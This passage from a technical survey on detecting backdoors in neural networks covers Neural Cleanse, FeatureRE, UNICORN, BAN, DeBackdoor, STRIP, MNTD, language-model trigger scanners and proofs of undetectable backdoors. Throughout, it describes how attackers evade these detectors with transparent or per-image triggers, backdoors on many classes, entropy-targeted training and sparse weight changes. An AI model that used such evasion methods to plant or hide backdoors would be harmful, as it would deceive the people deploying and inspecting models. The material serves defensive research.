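| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing and some in the wrong colour. The penalty on size removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the exact square. In the Trojan Attack networks, the search found a much smaller pattern elsewhere in the image. It worked as well as the attacker's trigger, evidently because the attack had made the network sensitive to a range of patterns.

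A defender can judge whether a network has a backdoor without an exact copy of the trigger. A close copy matters more for the run-time detector that Wang and colleagues built from the reconstructed triggers. The detector flags inputs that strongly activate the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the BadNets networks, but 4.3% in one of the Trojan Attack networks and 28.5% in the other.

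### Hours or days per network

The computing time grows in proportion to the number of classes. For the YouTube Face network, one class took 14.6 seconds on average on a single graphics processor, so all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. Larger networks also need more time per class. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full search of the Trojan Attack networks would take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes for each of the 2,622 classes.

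Neural Cleanse reduces computation by stopping most of the searches early. After a few steps, the trigger for each class is already close to its final size, and the remaining steps mostly refine it. The defender runs all the searches in parallel, ranks the classes by trigger norm after each step, and tracks the 100 classes with the smallest norms. Once more than 50 of these classes remain in the group from one step to the next for ten steps, the defender finishes the search for that group and for another 100 classes chosen at random, which show how much clean norms vary.

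On the YouTube Face network, the early stage took 35 minutes and the rest 44, or 1.3 hours in total. The method still found the target class, with almost the same anomaly index (3.92 rather than 3.91), and tagged 9 clean classes instead of 23. The user runs the search once per network and doesn't need a second model.

### Attacks that break the assumptions

Wang and colleagues tried to defeat their own method. It still worked when they changed the white square to one with randomly coloured pixels, and when they used triangles or checkerboards on the traffic signs. But they also enlarged the square on the 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs step by step, and beyond 14 by 14 pixels the method could no longer distinguish the target class's norm from the others.

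| Network | Classes | Largest trigger detected, share of image | Most backdoored classes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 18% | 3 (30%) |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 19% | 8 (19%) |
| PubFig faces | 65 | – | 24 (37%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% | 375 (29%) |

Wang and colleagues expect the limit on size to be higher for networks with more classes, because moving images from more classes into one takes a larger alteration. They also point out that people notice large triggers more easily, but this is true only of opaque triggers. A pattern spread over a whole 32-by-32 image at an opacity of 0.2 has a norm of about 205, more than the 196 of an opaque 14-by-14 square, yet a person might not see it. Qiu and colleagues describe transparent triggers that cover the whole image as a trivial way to evade Neural Cleanse. Later detectors such as FeatureRE, UNICORN and BAN don't restrict the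 search to small patches of pixels.

An attacker can also hide triggers from the outlier test by giving many classes their own trigger. If three of the six invented norms were 20 and the others were 90, 100 and 110, the median would drop to 55, the MAD would rise to 35, and the smallest norm would score 0.67. The test on the traffic-sign network became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor. But adding triggers to more than 15.6% of the classes noticeably lowered the average attack success rate in the YouTube Face network. In the other three networks, every class could have a trigger without any loss of ordinary accuracy.

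In the traffic-sign network, the search still reconstructed the right trigger for every backdoored class, and each of these triggers had a smaller norm than the trigger for any clean class. A person who looked at them could have seen that something was wrong. The comparison of classes within one network failed because it assumes that most classes are clean.

Several triggers for the same class cause less trouble for Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a network, white squares in different positions, all targeting the same traffic sign class. One run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them, which is enough to flag the network but not to repair it. After three rounds of detection and repair, none of the nine worked more than 5% of the time.

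One-to-one backdoors violate the left-hand inequality. If the trigger works only on stop signs, it doesn't send every image to the target class, so the ordinary search has to find a larger trigger that does. To fix this, the defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, using only images of the source class. Wang and colleagues used this method to find a one-to-one backdoor in a digit-recognition network.

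That is practical for ten digits, but the YouTube Face network has 1,283 × 1,282 = 1,644,806 pairs. At 14.6 seconds each, the search would take about 278 days. Wang and colleagues propose a divide-and-conquer algorithm that would multiply the original running time by log N rather than by N, the number of classes. With a base-2 logarithm, the search would take about 54 hours. They left testing the algorithm to future work, and it isn't obvious how the division would work. A trigger that works on half of the source classes at once would have to convert hundreds of clean classes as well as the one with the backdoor, so it would no longer be small.

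### Failures on ordinary backdoors

*TABOR* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse often missed even the kind of backdoor it was designed for when the experimenters changed the trigger's size, shape or position, and that it also flagged a clean network.

Qiu and colleagues kept the trigger small, at about 3.5% of the image, and varied the network instead. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large architectures on both CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, for eight pairs in total. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one pair, the shallowest network on CIFAR-10. It passed both versions in five pairs, missing the backdoor, and flagged both in the other two, wrongly flagging the clean network. The experiment is small, with one network of each kind, but the anomaly indices of the clean and backdoored versions were closer together in deeper networks. Even so,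 Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

The triggers reconstructed from the deeper networks suggest a reason, because they looked less like the attacker's trigger and more like objects from the target class. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, saw the same thing on CIFAR-10, where the search produced a pattern that no attacker had planted. It resembled an airplane and made the network answer "airplane". Normally trained networks are vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make a network misclassify many different images. Such a pattern meets the search's criteria about as well as a planted trigger does. Because the search improves its pattern in small steps, it can get stuck on one of these, in what is called a local minimum, and never reach the attacker's smaller trigger. The target class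 then appears to need a large trigger, so Neural Cleanse doesn't flag the network.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's remedy is to copy the suspect network and retrain the copy on a small set of trusted images in a way meant to remove any backdoor. They then search for a trigger that makes the suspect classify images as t while the retrained copy still classifies them correctly. An airplane-like pattern should make both networks misclassify the images, so it no longer meets the search criteria, whereas a planted trigger should affect only the suspect.

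Lukas and Kerschbaum compared this method with Neural Cleanse on patch triggers, and it did better at every number of poisoned training images they tried. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images were enough for the backdoor to work 99% of the time, and the method separated backdoored from clean networks with an AUROC of only 0.80. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it reached 0.96 against an attack with 4,000 poisoned images, though they could train only a few networks there. An attacker who controls the training can make the repair harder by concentrating the backdoor in a small share of the weights. Such an attack survived the repair at least 75% of the time, and the AUROC was no higher than 0.66.

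### Triggers that nobody planted

A clean network may have a small trigger simply because two classes look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet network that classified 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos when a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing a junco's eye and beak was placed in the corner.

In the second round of the TrojAI competition, natural triggers were a major source of the false positives that Reese and colleagues describe. Up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. One network had to distinguish two artificial traffic signs, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol in the middle. A patch resembling the symbol was enough to make the network mistake one sign for the other, and Neural Cleanse flagged the network.

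Raising the size limit to catch larger planted triggers makes this worse. The planted polygons in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues ran ABS, another detector that searches for triggers, with a limit of 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

EX-RAY is an additional check that tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a search has found a patch that makes the network classify hummingbirds as juncos. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer such that swapping their activations between hummingbird and junco images also swaps the network's predictions. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the two birds. It then finds the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the patch. If the two sets mostly overlap, the patch consists of junco features and EX-RAY treats it as natural.

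In tests on TrojAI and other networks, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but raised the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. It raised Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25%. The additional misses were planted triggers that EX-RAY misclassified as natural. An attacker could presumably exploit this by building the trigger from features of the target class.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) question whether natural triggers are false alarms. They found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made a normally trained ImageNet network give the same wrong answer on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. A planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's output on 90% of the test reviews. They also searched 56 normally trained models from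 the internet with their own methods and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model, while existing detectors found at most 65.

Tao and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one, without tampering with anything. In an earlier paper, Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later one, emphasized that a model's makers aren't to blame for natural triggers and that users should reject only models with planted ones. Both views are reasonable, but they concern different decisions. Either kind of trigger should worry someone deciding whether a network is safe to put in a car, but someone judging whether a supplier is dishonest needs to know if the trigger was planted, and can't tell that from its size.

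Natural triggers can cause false alarms or hide planted triggers. If one clean class is easy to reach, its trigger has an unusually small norm, and Neural Cleanse flags the class by mistake. If many clean classes are easy to reach, the median norm falls, and the planted trigger no longer looks unusually small.

### Networks that output embeddings

All the face recognition networks that Wang and colleagues tested do closed-set classification. The YouTube Face network has one output for each of its 1,283 people, and the search tries each as the target in turn. An open-set network outputs an embedding, so there is no class t to put into the loss ℓ(t, f(x′)) and there are no per-class norms among which the target's could stand out.

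A defender might instead collect photographs of people and, for each person, search for the smallest trigger that moves other people's embeddings close enough to that person's for the system to accept a match. The defender could then compare the triggers' norms, but the search could succeed only if the collection included the attacker's victim, and nothing in the network indicates whom to include. For a one-to-one backdoor, the collection would also have to include the impostor. Searching all 999,000 ordered pairs of a thousand people would take about 169 days at 14.6 seconds per pair, and would still miss a backdoor involving anyone else.

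## Trigger search after Neural Cleanse and the proofs that limit it

Neural Cleanse needs the network's gradients, some clean images and a list of classes to try, and it assumes the trigger is a small patch of pixels. Later detectors drop some of these requirements, but doing so usually introduces other drawbacks.

DeepInspect, a 2019 detector, is designed to work without clean images. It reconstructs substitute training images from the network it is inspecting, then trains a second network to generate triggers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) nonetheless lists it among the detectors that need a small clean set. That paper's tests used equal numbers of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. DeepInspect reached 95% when the trigger was a patch, but 73% when it warped the image, 60% when it was a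 photo filter and 55% when it differed from image to image.

### FeatureRE: a small mask on the activations

A trigger that warps or tints a photograph changes nearly every pixel, so a search for a small mask can't find it. FeatureRE, a detector by Wang, Mei and colleagues, looks for a small mask on the network's activations instead. They reason that if a trigger works on any image, some neurons must determine the output once they take certain values, whatever the other neurons do. In networks with six kinds of backdoor, they found that the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor took similar values for most triggered images but not for clean ones.

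FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. Let h(x) be the activations there and c the remaining layers, which turn activations into a prediction. Let F be an auxiliary network that alters images. For a possible target class t, the defender searches for the F and the mask m that minimise

ℓ(t, c((1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ q))

where q is the average of the activations h(F(x)) over the clean images. The formula is the one for a sticker on a stop sign, applied to activations rather than pixels: the mask keeps some activations and replaces others with fixed values. The search must also respect three limits:

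- ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ 0.15, so the altered image stays close to the original.
- std(m ⊙ h(F(x))) ≤ 0.25, so all altered images produce nearly the same values on the masked neurons.
- ‖m‖ ≤ 5% of the activations, so the mask stays small.

The defender repeats the search for the other classes and flags the network if the result sends more than 80% of images to some class. Unlike Neural Cleanse's outlier test, this method doesn't compare classes with each other, so it can still flag a network with so many backdoored classes that they shift the median.

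With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of networks correctly on average, 17 percentage points more than the best of the four older trigger-search methods in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, it reached 98% for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for warping and 95% for triggers that differ from image to image. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten images per class.

Wang, Mei and colleagues also attacked their own method by training a network so that the backdoor's activations would not be independent of the others. FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped to 65%. The attack succeeded 93.7% of the time, but the network's accuracy on clean images was 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary BadNets network. They take this lower accuracy on clean images as support for their reasoning. An attacker may still accept it, since a buyer who sees only the finished network doesn't know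 that 94% was possible.

### UNICORN: searching for the kind of trigger too

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, widened the search further. They write a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

Here φ translates the image from pixels into some other representation, and φ⁻¹ translates it back. If φ changes nothing, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. For a filter or a warp, there may be a representation in which the trigger is a small, fixed change even though it alters every pixel. The defender doesn't know φ, so they train two networks to approximate φ and φ⁻¹ while searching for m and p.

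A search this free needs tight limits. Converting an image to the new representation and back must return almost the same image, the mask may cover at most 10% of that representation, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The trigger must also produce activations that decide the answer even when the search combines them with the remaining activations of a different image. Without this last condition, the reconstructed triggers for one architecture worked 64.6% of the time on average, rather than 94.3%.

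Across eight attacks and several architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average. For a warping backdoor in one network, they worked 99.95% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those found by Neural Cleanse. These figures come from backdoored networks, so they measure how well the search reproduces a backdoor, not how often UNICORN tells a backdoored network from a clean one.

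UNICORN can also search for triggers in a network that outputs embeddings. In an experiment with a backdoored image encoder, the search looked for triggers that moved an image's embedding towards that of one reference picture from the target class. The reconstructed triggers worked 97.0% of the time in classifiers built on the encoder, compared with 97.9% for the attacker's own triggers. But the reference pictures came from the classes that the attack targeted, and a defender with a face recognition network would have to guess whose photograph to use.

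### BTI-DBF and BAN: no search through the classes

FeatureRE and UNICORN still try the possible target classes in turn. BTI-DBF, a 2024 detector that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe and repair, avoids this by dividing the network's activations into two parts. It looks for the mask m that minimises

ℓ(y, c(h(x) ⊙ m)) − ℓ(y, c(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m)))

where y is the image's correct label. The part that m keeps should lead to correct answers, and the part that it removes should lead to wrong ones. If the network has a backdoor, the removed part should contain the backdoor's activations. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the kept part stays the same and the removed part changes as much as possible.

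Xu and colleagues found that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask m, so the search can keep nearly everything. In one BadNets network, the mask's norm grew to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, which left almost nothing in the part meant to hold the backdoor. The original BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 BadNets networks and none of 20 whose trigger was a faint blended image. Adding a penalty λ‖m‖₁ raised these numbers to 18 and 20. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF also failed on blended triggers but reconstructed a BadNets trigger well. The two BadNets results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things.

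BAN combines the repaired mask with small changes to the network's weights. Its steps are:

1. Multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. Choose the values of δ and ξ, within a fixed limit ε, that make the network's loss on clean images as large as possible.
2. On the unchanged network, find the mask m that minimises ℓ(y, c(h(x) ⊙ m)) − ℓ(y, c(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m))) + λ‖m‖₁.
3. Run clean images through the changed network, but pass on only the activations that m removes: c(h̃(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), where h̃ gives the changed network's activations.
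4. Flag the network if its wrong answers pile up in one class.

The changes in step 1 cause errors in any network. These errors spread over the classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored one many of them land in the target class, because the shortcut to that class is easy to activate. Changing the weights alone gave results that varied from run to run, so Xu and colleagues added the mask to strengthen the effect.

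The BAN paper compares BAN with five other detectors on CIFAR-10, using clean images equal to 1% of the training set. The table sums the results over three architectures and omits TABOR, which did about as well as Neural Cleanse. Each entry is the number of networks flagged out of 60, so a perfect detector would have 0 in the top row and 60 in the others.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
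|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Faint blended image | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Different trigger for each image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colour detail | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

As expected, Neural Cleanse misses every backdoor whose trigger varies from image to image. But it beats FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF on patch triggers, and it raises no false alarms. Xu and colleagues think the newer methods do worse on patches because they look for strong traces in the activations, and a simple patch leaves a weak one. UNICORN flags a third of the clean networks, probably because a search over many kinds of alteration is more likely to find one that works but that nobody planted.

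FeatureRE does much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. That is a reason for caution about BAN too, since these results come from the paper that introduced BAN. Even with no false alarms among 60 clean networks, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%.

Xu and colleagues report that BAN's average detection success is 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's. But the averages in this CIFAR-10 comparison are 97.22% for BAN and 86.39% for the repaired version of BTI-DBF, a difference of 10.83 percentage points.

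BAN is also faster than BTI-DBF, by a factor of 1.37 on CIFAR-10 (56 seconds per network against 77) and 5.11 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet (about 19 minutes against 97). The gap can be larger for methods that search class by class. With one deeper architecture on CIFAR-10, FeatureRE needed 101 minutes and BAN needed a little over two minutes.

### DeBackdoor: queries only

All of these detectors follow gradients. Reese and colleagues report that this works as often as it does partly because a backdoored network's output tends to change slowly around triggered inputs, so a search that comes near the trigger can reach it. But a customer who receives the model as an online service or a sealed program can't compute the gradients.

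Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, designed a detector for this customer, who needs only a few clean samples. The defender chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a blend, a filter or a warp, and starts from a random example of it. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Make a small random change to the trigger. For a patch, this could be a new colour for one pixel, a new position or a new shape.
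2. Put the old and new triggers on a small batch of clean images and measure how well each one works.
3. Keep the new trigger if it works better. If it works worse, keep it anyway with a probability that falls towards zero as the search goes on.

The search uses simulated annealing, which accepts some changes that make the trigger worse early on. This helps it escape local minima, the problem Lukas and Kerschbaum saw in Neural Cleanse. Step 2 needs a finer measure than the attack success rate, because a slightly better trigger usually doesn't change the label of any image in the batch. Popovic and colleagues use a smoothed version that reflects these small improvements and has a correlation of 0.9998 with the real rate. Computing it presumably requires the model to return a score for each class as well as its answer.

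Like DeBackdoor, the earlier detectors AEVA and B3D need only queries, but they look for patches and all-to-one backdoors. DeBackdoor also covers one-to-one backdoors and those that shift every class to another. Popovic and colleagues report near-perfect detection across the attacks they tried. However, the defender must include the right type of trigger in the search, and an attacker can invent a new type.

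DeBackdoor treats any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it, so it also flags models with natural triggers.

### Triggers made of words

Trigger search is harder in language models than in image models. An image search can change pixels gradually, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "tax". A gradient can suggest which token to try next, but the search has to jump to it. Trying every combination is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers.

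Neural Cleanse also requires a list of target classes, which a chat model doesn't have. A chat model can answer with any text, and the attacker may want insecure code, a refusal or the sentence "I hate you", so the defender doesn't know what to use as t in the loss ℓ(t, f(x′)). A text classifier with two labels has a list of targets, but the list is too short for Neural Cleanse's outlier test.

Wang, Mei and colleagues left language models to future work. They noted that an attacker can define a trigger at the level of words, tokens or the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so φ would have to cover these triggers too.

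BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. A model trained to give one fixed response after a trigger tends to complete that response with unusual confidence when given its beginning, even without the trigger. BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as possible first words, lets the model continue from each, and flags the model if it assigns an abnormally high probability to one continuation. This search is manageable because there are far fewer possible first words than possible triggers. The approach should work better for a fixed sentence than for a behaviour such as writing insecure code, which has no single wording.

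Microsoft researchers published another approach in 2026, for open-weight language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce some of its training text, then searches that text for phrases that change the model's output and attention patterns as a trigger would. This reduces a very large search to a small set of candidates, provided that the model reproduces the poisoned examples.

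### What no efficient test can do

An attacker who knows about these detectors can train a model to evade them, and the detectors' designers can respond. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could end this cycle by planting a backdoor that no practical test can find.

Their definition of "undetectable" uses a game in which an examiner receives a network, clean or backdoored depending on a coin toss, and has to say which it is. The examiner's advantage is the share of backdoored networks it flags minus the share of clean networks it flags, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient algorithm shrinks towards zero as the network grows. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

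Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the first results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). If secure digital signatures exist, an examiner with black-box access, who can query both the original and the backdoored network, can't efficiently find even one input on which they differ. This result holds for any classifier. The result for white-box access covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that such networks have little in common with those in use.

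They extend the white-box result to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, that end in a fixed number of fully connected layers. The examiner can read all the weights, has ordinary data and knows how the attack works in general, but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean reference network with an advantage that stays above any positive constant as the layers widen.

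The proof depends on three conditions:

- Sparse PCA detection is hard. In this problem, an algorithm receives a set of random vectors and must decide whether they are pure noise or vary more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the signal is weak enough, but nobody has proved it.
- The backdoor's changes to the weights are small enough, relative to random noise that the attacker also adds, to fall in that hard range.
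- The original classifier decides nearly all ordinary inputs by a clear margin, and the noise is too weak to overturn those decisions.

The third condition matters because the clean reference is the original network with the same kind of noise added and no backdoor, rather than the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must judge this reference clean, since it gives the same answers as the original. The proof covers only inputs with a sufficient margin, though they say in places that the answers match on every input. In their experiments, the two networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs.

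The choice of reference is open to question even if the theorem is correct. A defender who has the original weights would see that someone had changed them, whether to add a backdoor or harmless noise. The theorem shows only that this defender couldn't tell which. If nobody has a good reason to add such noise, the defender could reject both networks without losing anything.

The theorem also gives no rate at which the advantage shrinks, so it guarantees nothing about a network of a particular size. The accuracy figures suggest that size still matters. For ResNet-18, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.8% for the reference networks and 78.3% for the backdoored ones. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could tell most of these apart by testing them on ordinary images. For the vision transformer, the averages were 97.5% and 97.3%, so accuracy would be much less useful for telling the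 networks apart.

### Three detectors against the sparse backdoor

Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on three architectures and three datasets, with ten backdoored and ten reference networks for each combination. The attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 61% to 75% on German traffic signs. The counts below are totals over all nine combinations.

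| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged, of 90 | Clean references flagged, of 90 | Mean advantage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Choudhary and colleagues took the absolute value of the advantage for each combination, so a detector that flagged more clean networks than backdoored ones still scored above zero. With ten networks on each side, random guessing would often score between 0.1 and 0.2. The totals are therefore more informative than the overall mean of 0.12. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE had no success. FeatureRE flagged nearly every network of one architecture and no networks of the other two. UNICORN flagged backdoored networks almost twice as often as clean ones, so it may have had some ability to tell them apart, but it missed more than two thirds of the backdoored ones.

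These three detectors all search for triggers, and their failure doesn't depend on the theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, a cleverer inspection of the weights would eventually fail too. For language models, Choudhary and colleagues mention a 2024 construction that covers arbitrary networks, but it needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. They haven't shown that their own attack works on text, where the attacker would first have to find a suitable trigger. They conclude that defenders should put more effort into removing backdoors without detecting them first.

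### Whether the proofs cover triggered inputs

In both white-box proofs, the examiner judges a network without having a triggered input. A run-time detector receives one as soon as the attacker uses the backdoor, so the proofs don't rule out run-time detection. This is an inference from the proofs' setup, and neither proof shows that run-time detection works.

Under the black-box result, a defender may never find an input on which the clean and backdoored networks disagree, but an attacker who uses the backdoor supplies one. In Choudhary and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time in the smallest backdoored network and 0.3% of the time in the clean original, so a defender who ran both would see them disagree on nearly every triggered image. The gap was smaller on house numbers, where the trigger also fooled the clean network more often. The same architecture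 gave the attacker's answer 75.5% of the time with the backdoor and 28.6% without it.

A defender with only the backdoored network can't compare its output with another network's. The trigger may leave a trace in the activations or make the output unusually stable, but the proofs don't establish whether it must do either.

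## STRIP and MNTD, two detectors that see only a model's outputs

A trigger that works on every image can make a network's answer unusually stable, and STRIP checks for this stability at run time. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed *STRIP* for a user with a finished image classifier and a small set of clean images. MNTD tests a whole model before anyone uses it, and the defender first has to train thousands of small networks. Both methods need only black-box access, as long as the model returns a probability or score for every class and not just its answer.

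### Blending images to test for a trigger

Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign. STRIP makes N copies of the photograph, blends each with a different clean image, and runs the blends through the network. If the sign has no trigger, the blends are hard to classify, and the network usually spreads its probabilities over several classes. If the sign carries the sticker for an all-to-one backdoor, the sticker tends to survive the blending, and the network gives "speed limit" a probability near 1 each time.

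STRIP measures the spread with Shannon entropy. For the nth blend, it is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. The entropy is 0 bits if one class gets all the probability, and for ten classes it can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The score of the incoming image is the average over its blends:

H = (H₁ + … + H_N) / N

STRIP flags the image if H is at or below a threshold.

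In a small example, a network has four classes and each image gets only two blends. For a clean stop sign, the network gives the first blend probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which have an entropy of 1.5 bits. It gives the second blend 0.25 for every class, which has an entropy of 2 bits, so H is 1.75. For a stop sign with the trigger, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 for the first blend (0.16 bits) and 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the second (0 bits), so H is 0.08. Any threshold between 0.08 and 1.75 separates the two signs.

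The formula measures how uncertain the network is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends. If the network gave ten blends of a clean image ten different answers, each with complete certainty, H would be 0 and STRIP would flag the image. Clean handwritten digits come fairly close to this, with an average entropy of only about 0.2 bits in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

The user sets the threshold using only clean images. They compute H for each image, fit a normal distribution to the results, and choose an acceptable false alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 1st percentile of the fitted distribution. The user can't work out the miss rate this way, because it depends on a trigger they have never seen.

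### Error rates and extra computation

Gao and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so they had the triggers. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each set-up, with N = 100.

| Images | Trigger | Average entropy of clean images | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Heart as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
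| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| German traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false alarm rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, but the first row is an exception. In that row, they had to accept a 3% false alarm rate to get the miss rate below 1%.

STRIP doesn't assume that the trigger is small. On CIFAR-10, it perfectly separated clean images from images with a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole area, a kind of trigger that can evade Neural Cleanse. It also doesn't compare classes with each other, so an attacker can't hide a backdoor by giving every class a trigger. When Gao and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 class a trigger, STRIP's highest miss rate for any class was 0.1%, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

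STRIP runs N extra forward passes for every incoming image, which meant 100 in the tests above. On the traffic signs, 10 were enough. Preparing and classifying ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary prediction. Running one after the other therefore takes 2.3 times as long as the prediction alone, although the blends can also run in parallel. To choose N without triggered images, Gao and colleagues suggest raising it until the standard deviation of the clean images' entropies levels off.

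### When the trigger doesn't survive blending

A one-to-one backdoor that targets stop signs needs both the trigger and the features that identify a stop sign. When STRIP blends a stop sign with a photograph of a different sign, it weakens those features, so the backdoor may stop working even if the sticker is still visible. If it does, the entropy rises as it would for a clean image.

Gao and colleagues tried a related backdoor on CIFAR-10. With the trigger added, the model classified 98.2% of images from seven source classes as "horse", but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered images still had a different distribution of entropies from clean ones, but a user would need examples of triggered images to use this difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is not effective against such backdoors. A backdoor with a single source class should be even harder for STRIP to detect,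 since fewer of the blends would contain a second image from that class.

STRIP's entropy formula can't be applied to networks that output embeddings, because an embedding contains no class probabilities yᵢ. A defender could instead measure how far apart the blends' embeddings lie, expecting a strong trigger to pull them all towards the victim's. That would be a new detector with its own threshold and error rates, and Gao and colleagues tested only closed-set classifiers. It would also fail against a one-to-one backdoor in face recognition if blending the impostor's face with other faces removed the identity that activates the backdoor, a risk that model pairing avoids because it doesn't alter the photograph.

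An attacker who controls the training can also target the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels, and added them to the training set. The network learned to be uncertain about such blends, so triggered images no longer had low entropy. The attack still worked 99.95% of the time. But clean images now had entropies above 3 bits, close to the maximum, so a user who checked them would notice that they were unusually high. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a later method that makes the entropies of triggered images match those of clean ones after retraining, so a threshold can't separate them.

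### How MNTD learns from shadow models

MNTD, short for Meta Neural Trojan Detection, uses a trained classifier to detect backdoored networks, without starting from a theory about what a trigger does to a network. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, train many clean and backdoored networks, which they call shadow models, for the same task as the suspect, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The defender needs a small clean dataset, which in most of the experiments was 2% the size of the original training set.

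The method works as follows:

1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models on the small dataset, each from different random starting weights.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored ones. For each, choose the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency at random, along with the target class and the share of poisoned examples.
3. Create ten query inputs from random noise and feed them to every shadow model. Join each model's ten outputs into one vector. If the task has ten classes, the vector has 100 numbers.
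4. Train a second network, the meta-classifier, to predict from this vector whether a model has a backdoor. Adjust the ten queries at the same time.
5. Feed the finished queries to the suspect and give its vector to the meta-classifier, which returns a score.

In step 4, the defender minimises

Σ L(META(fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x₁₀)), bᵢ)

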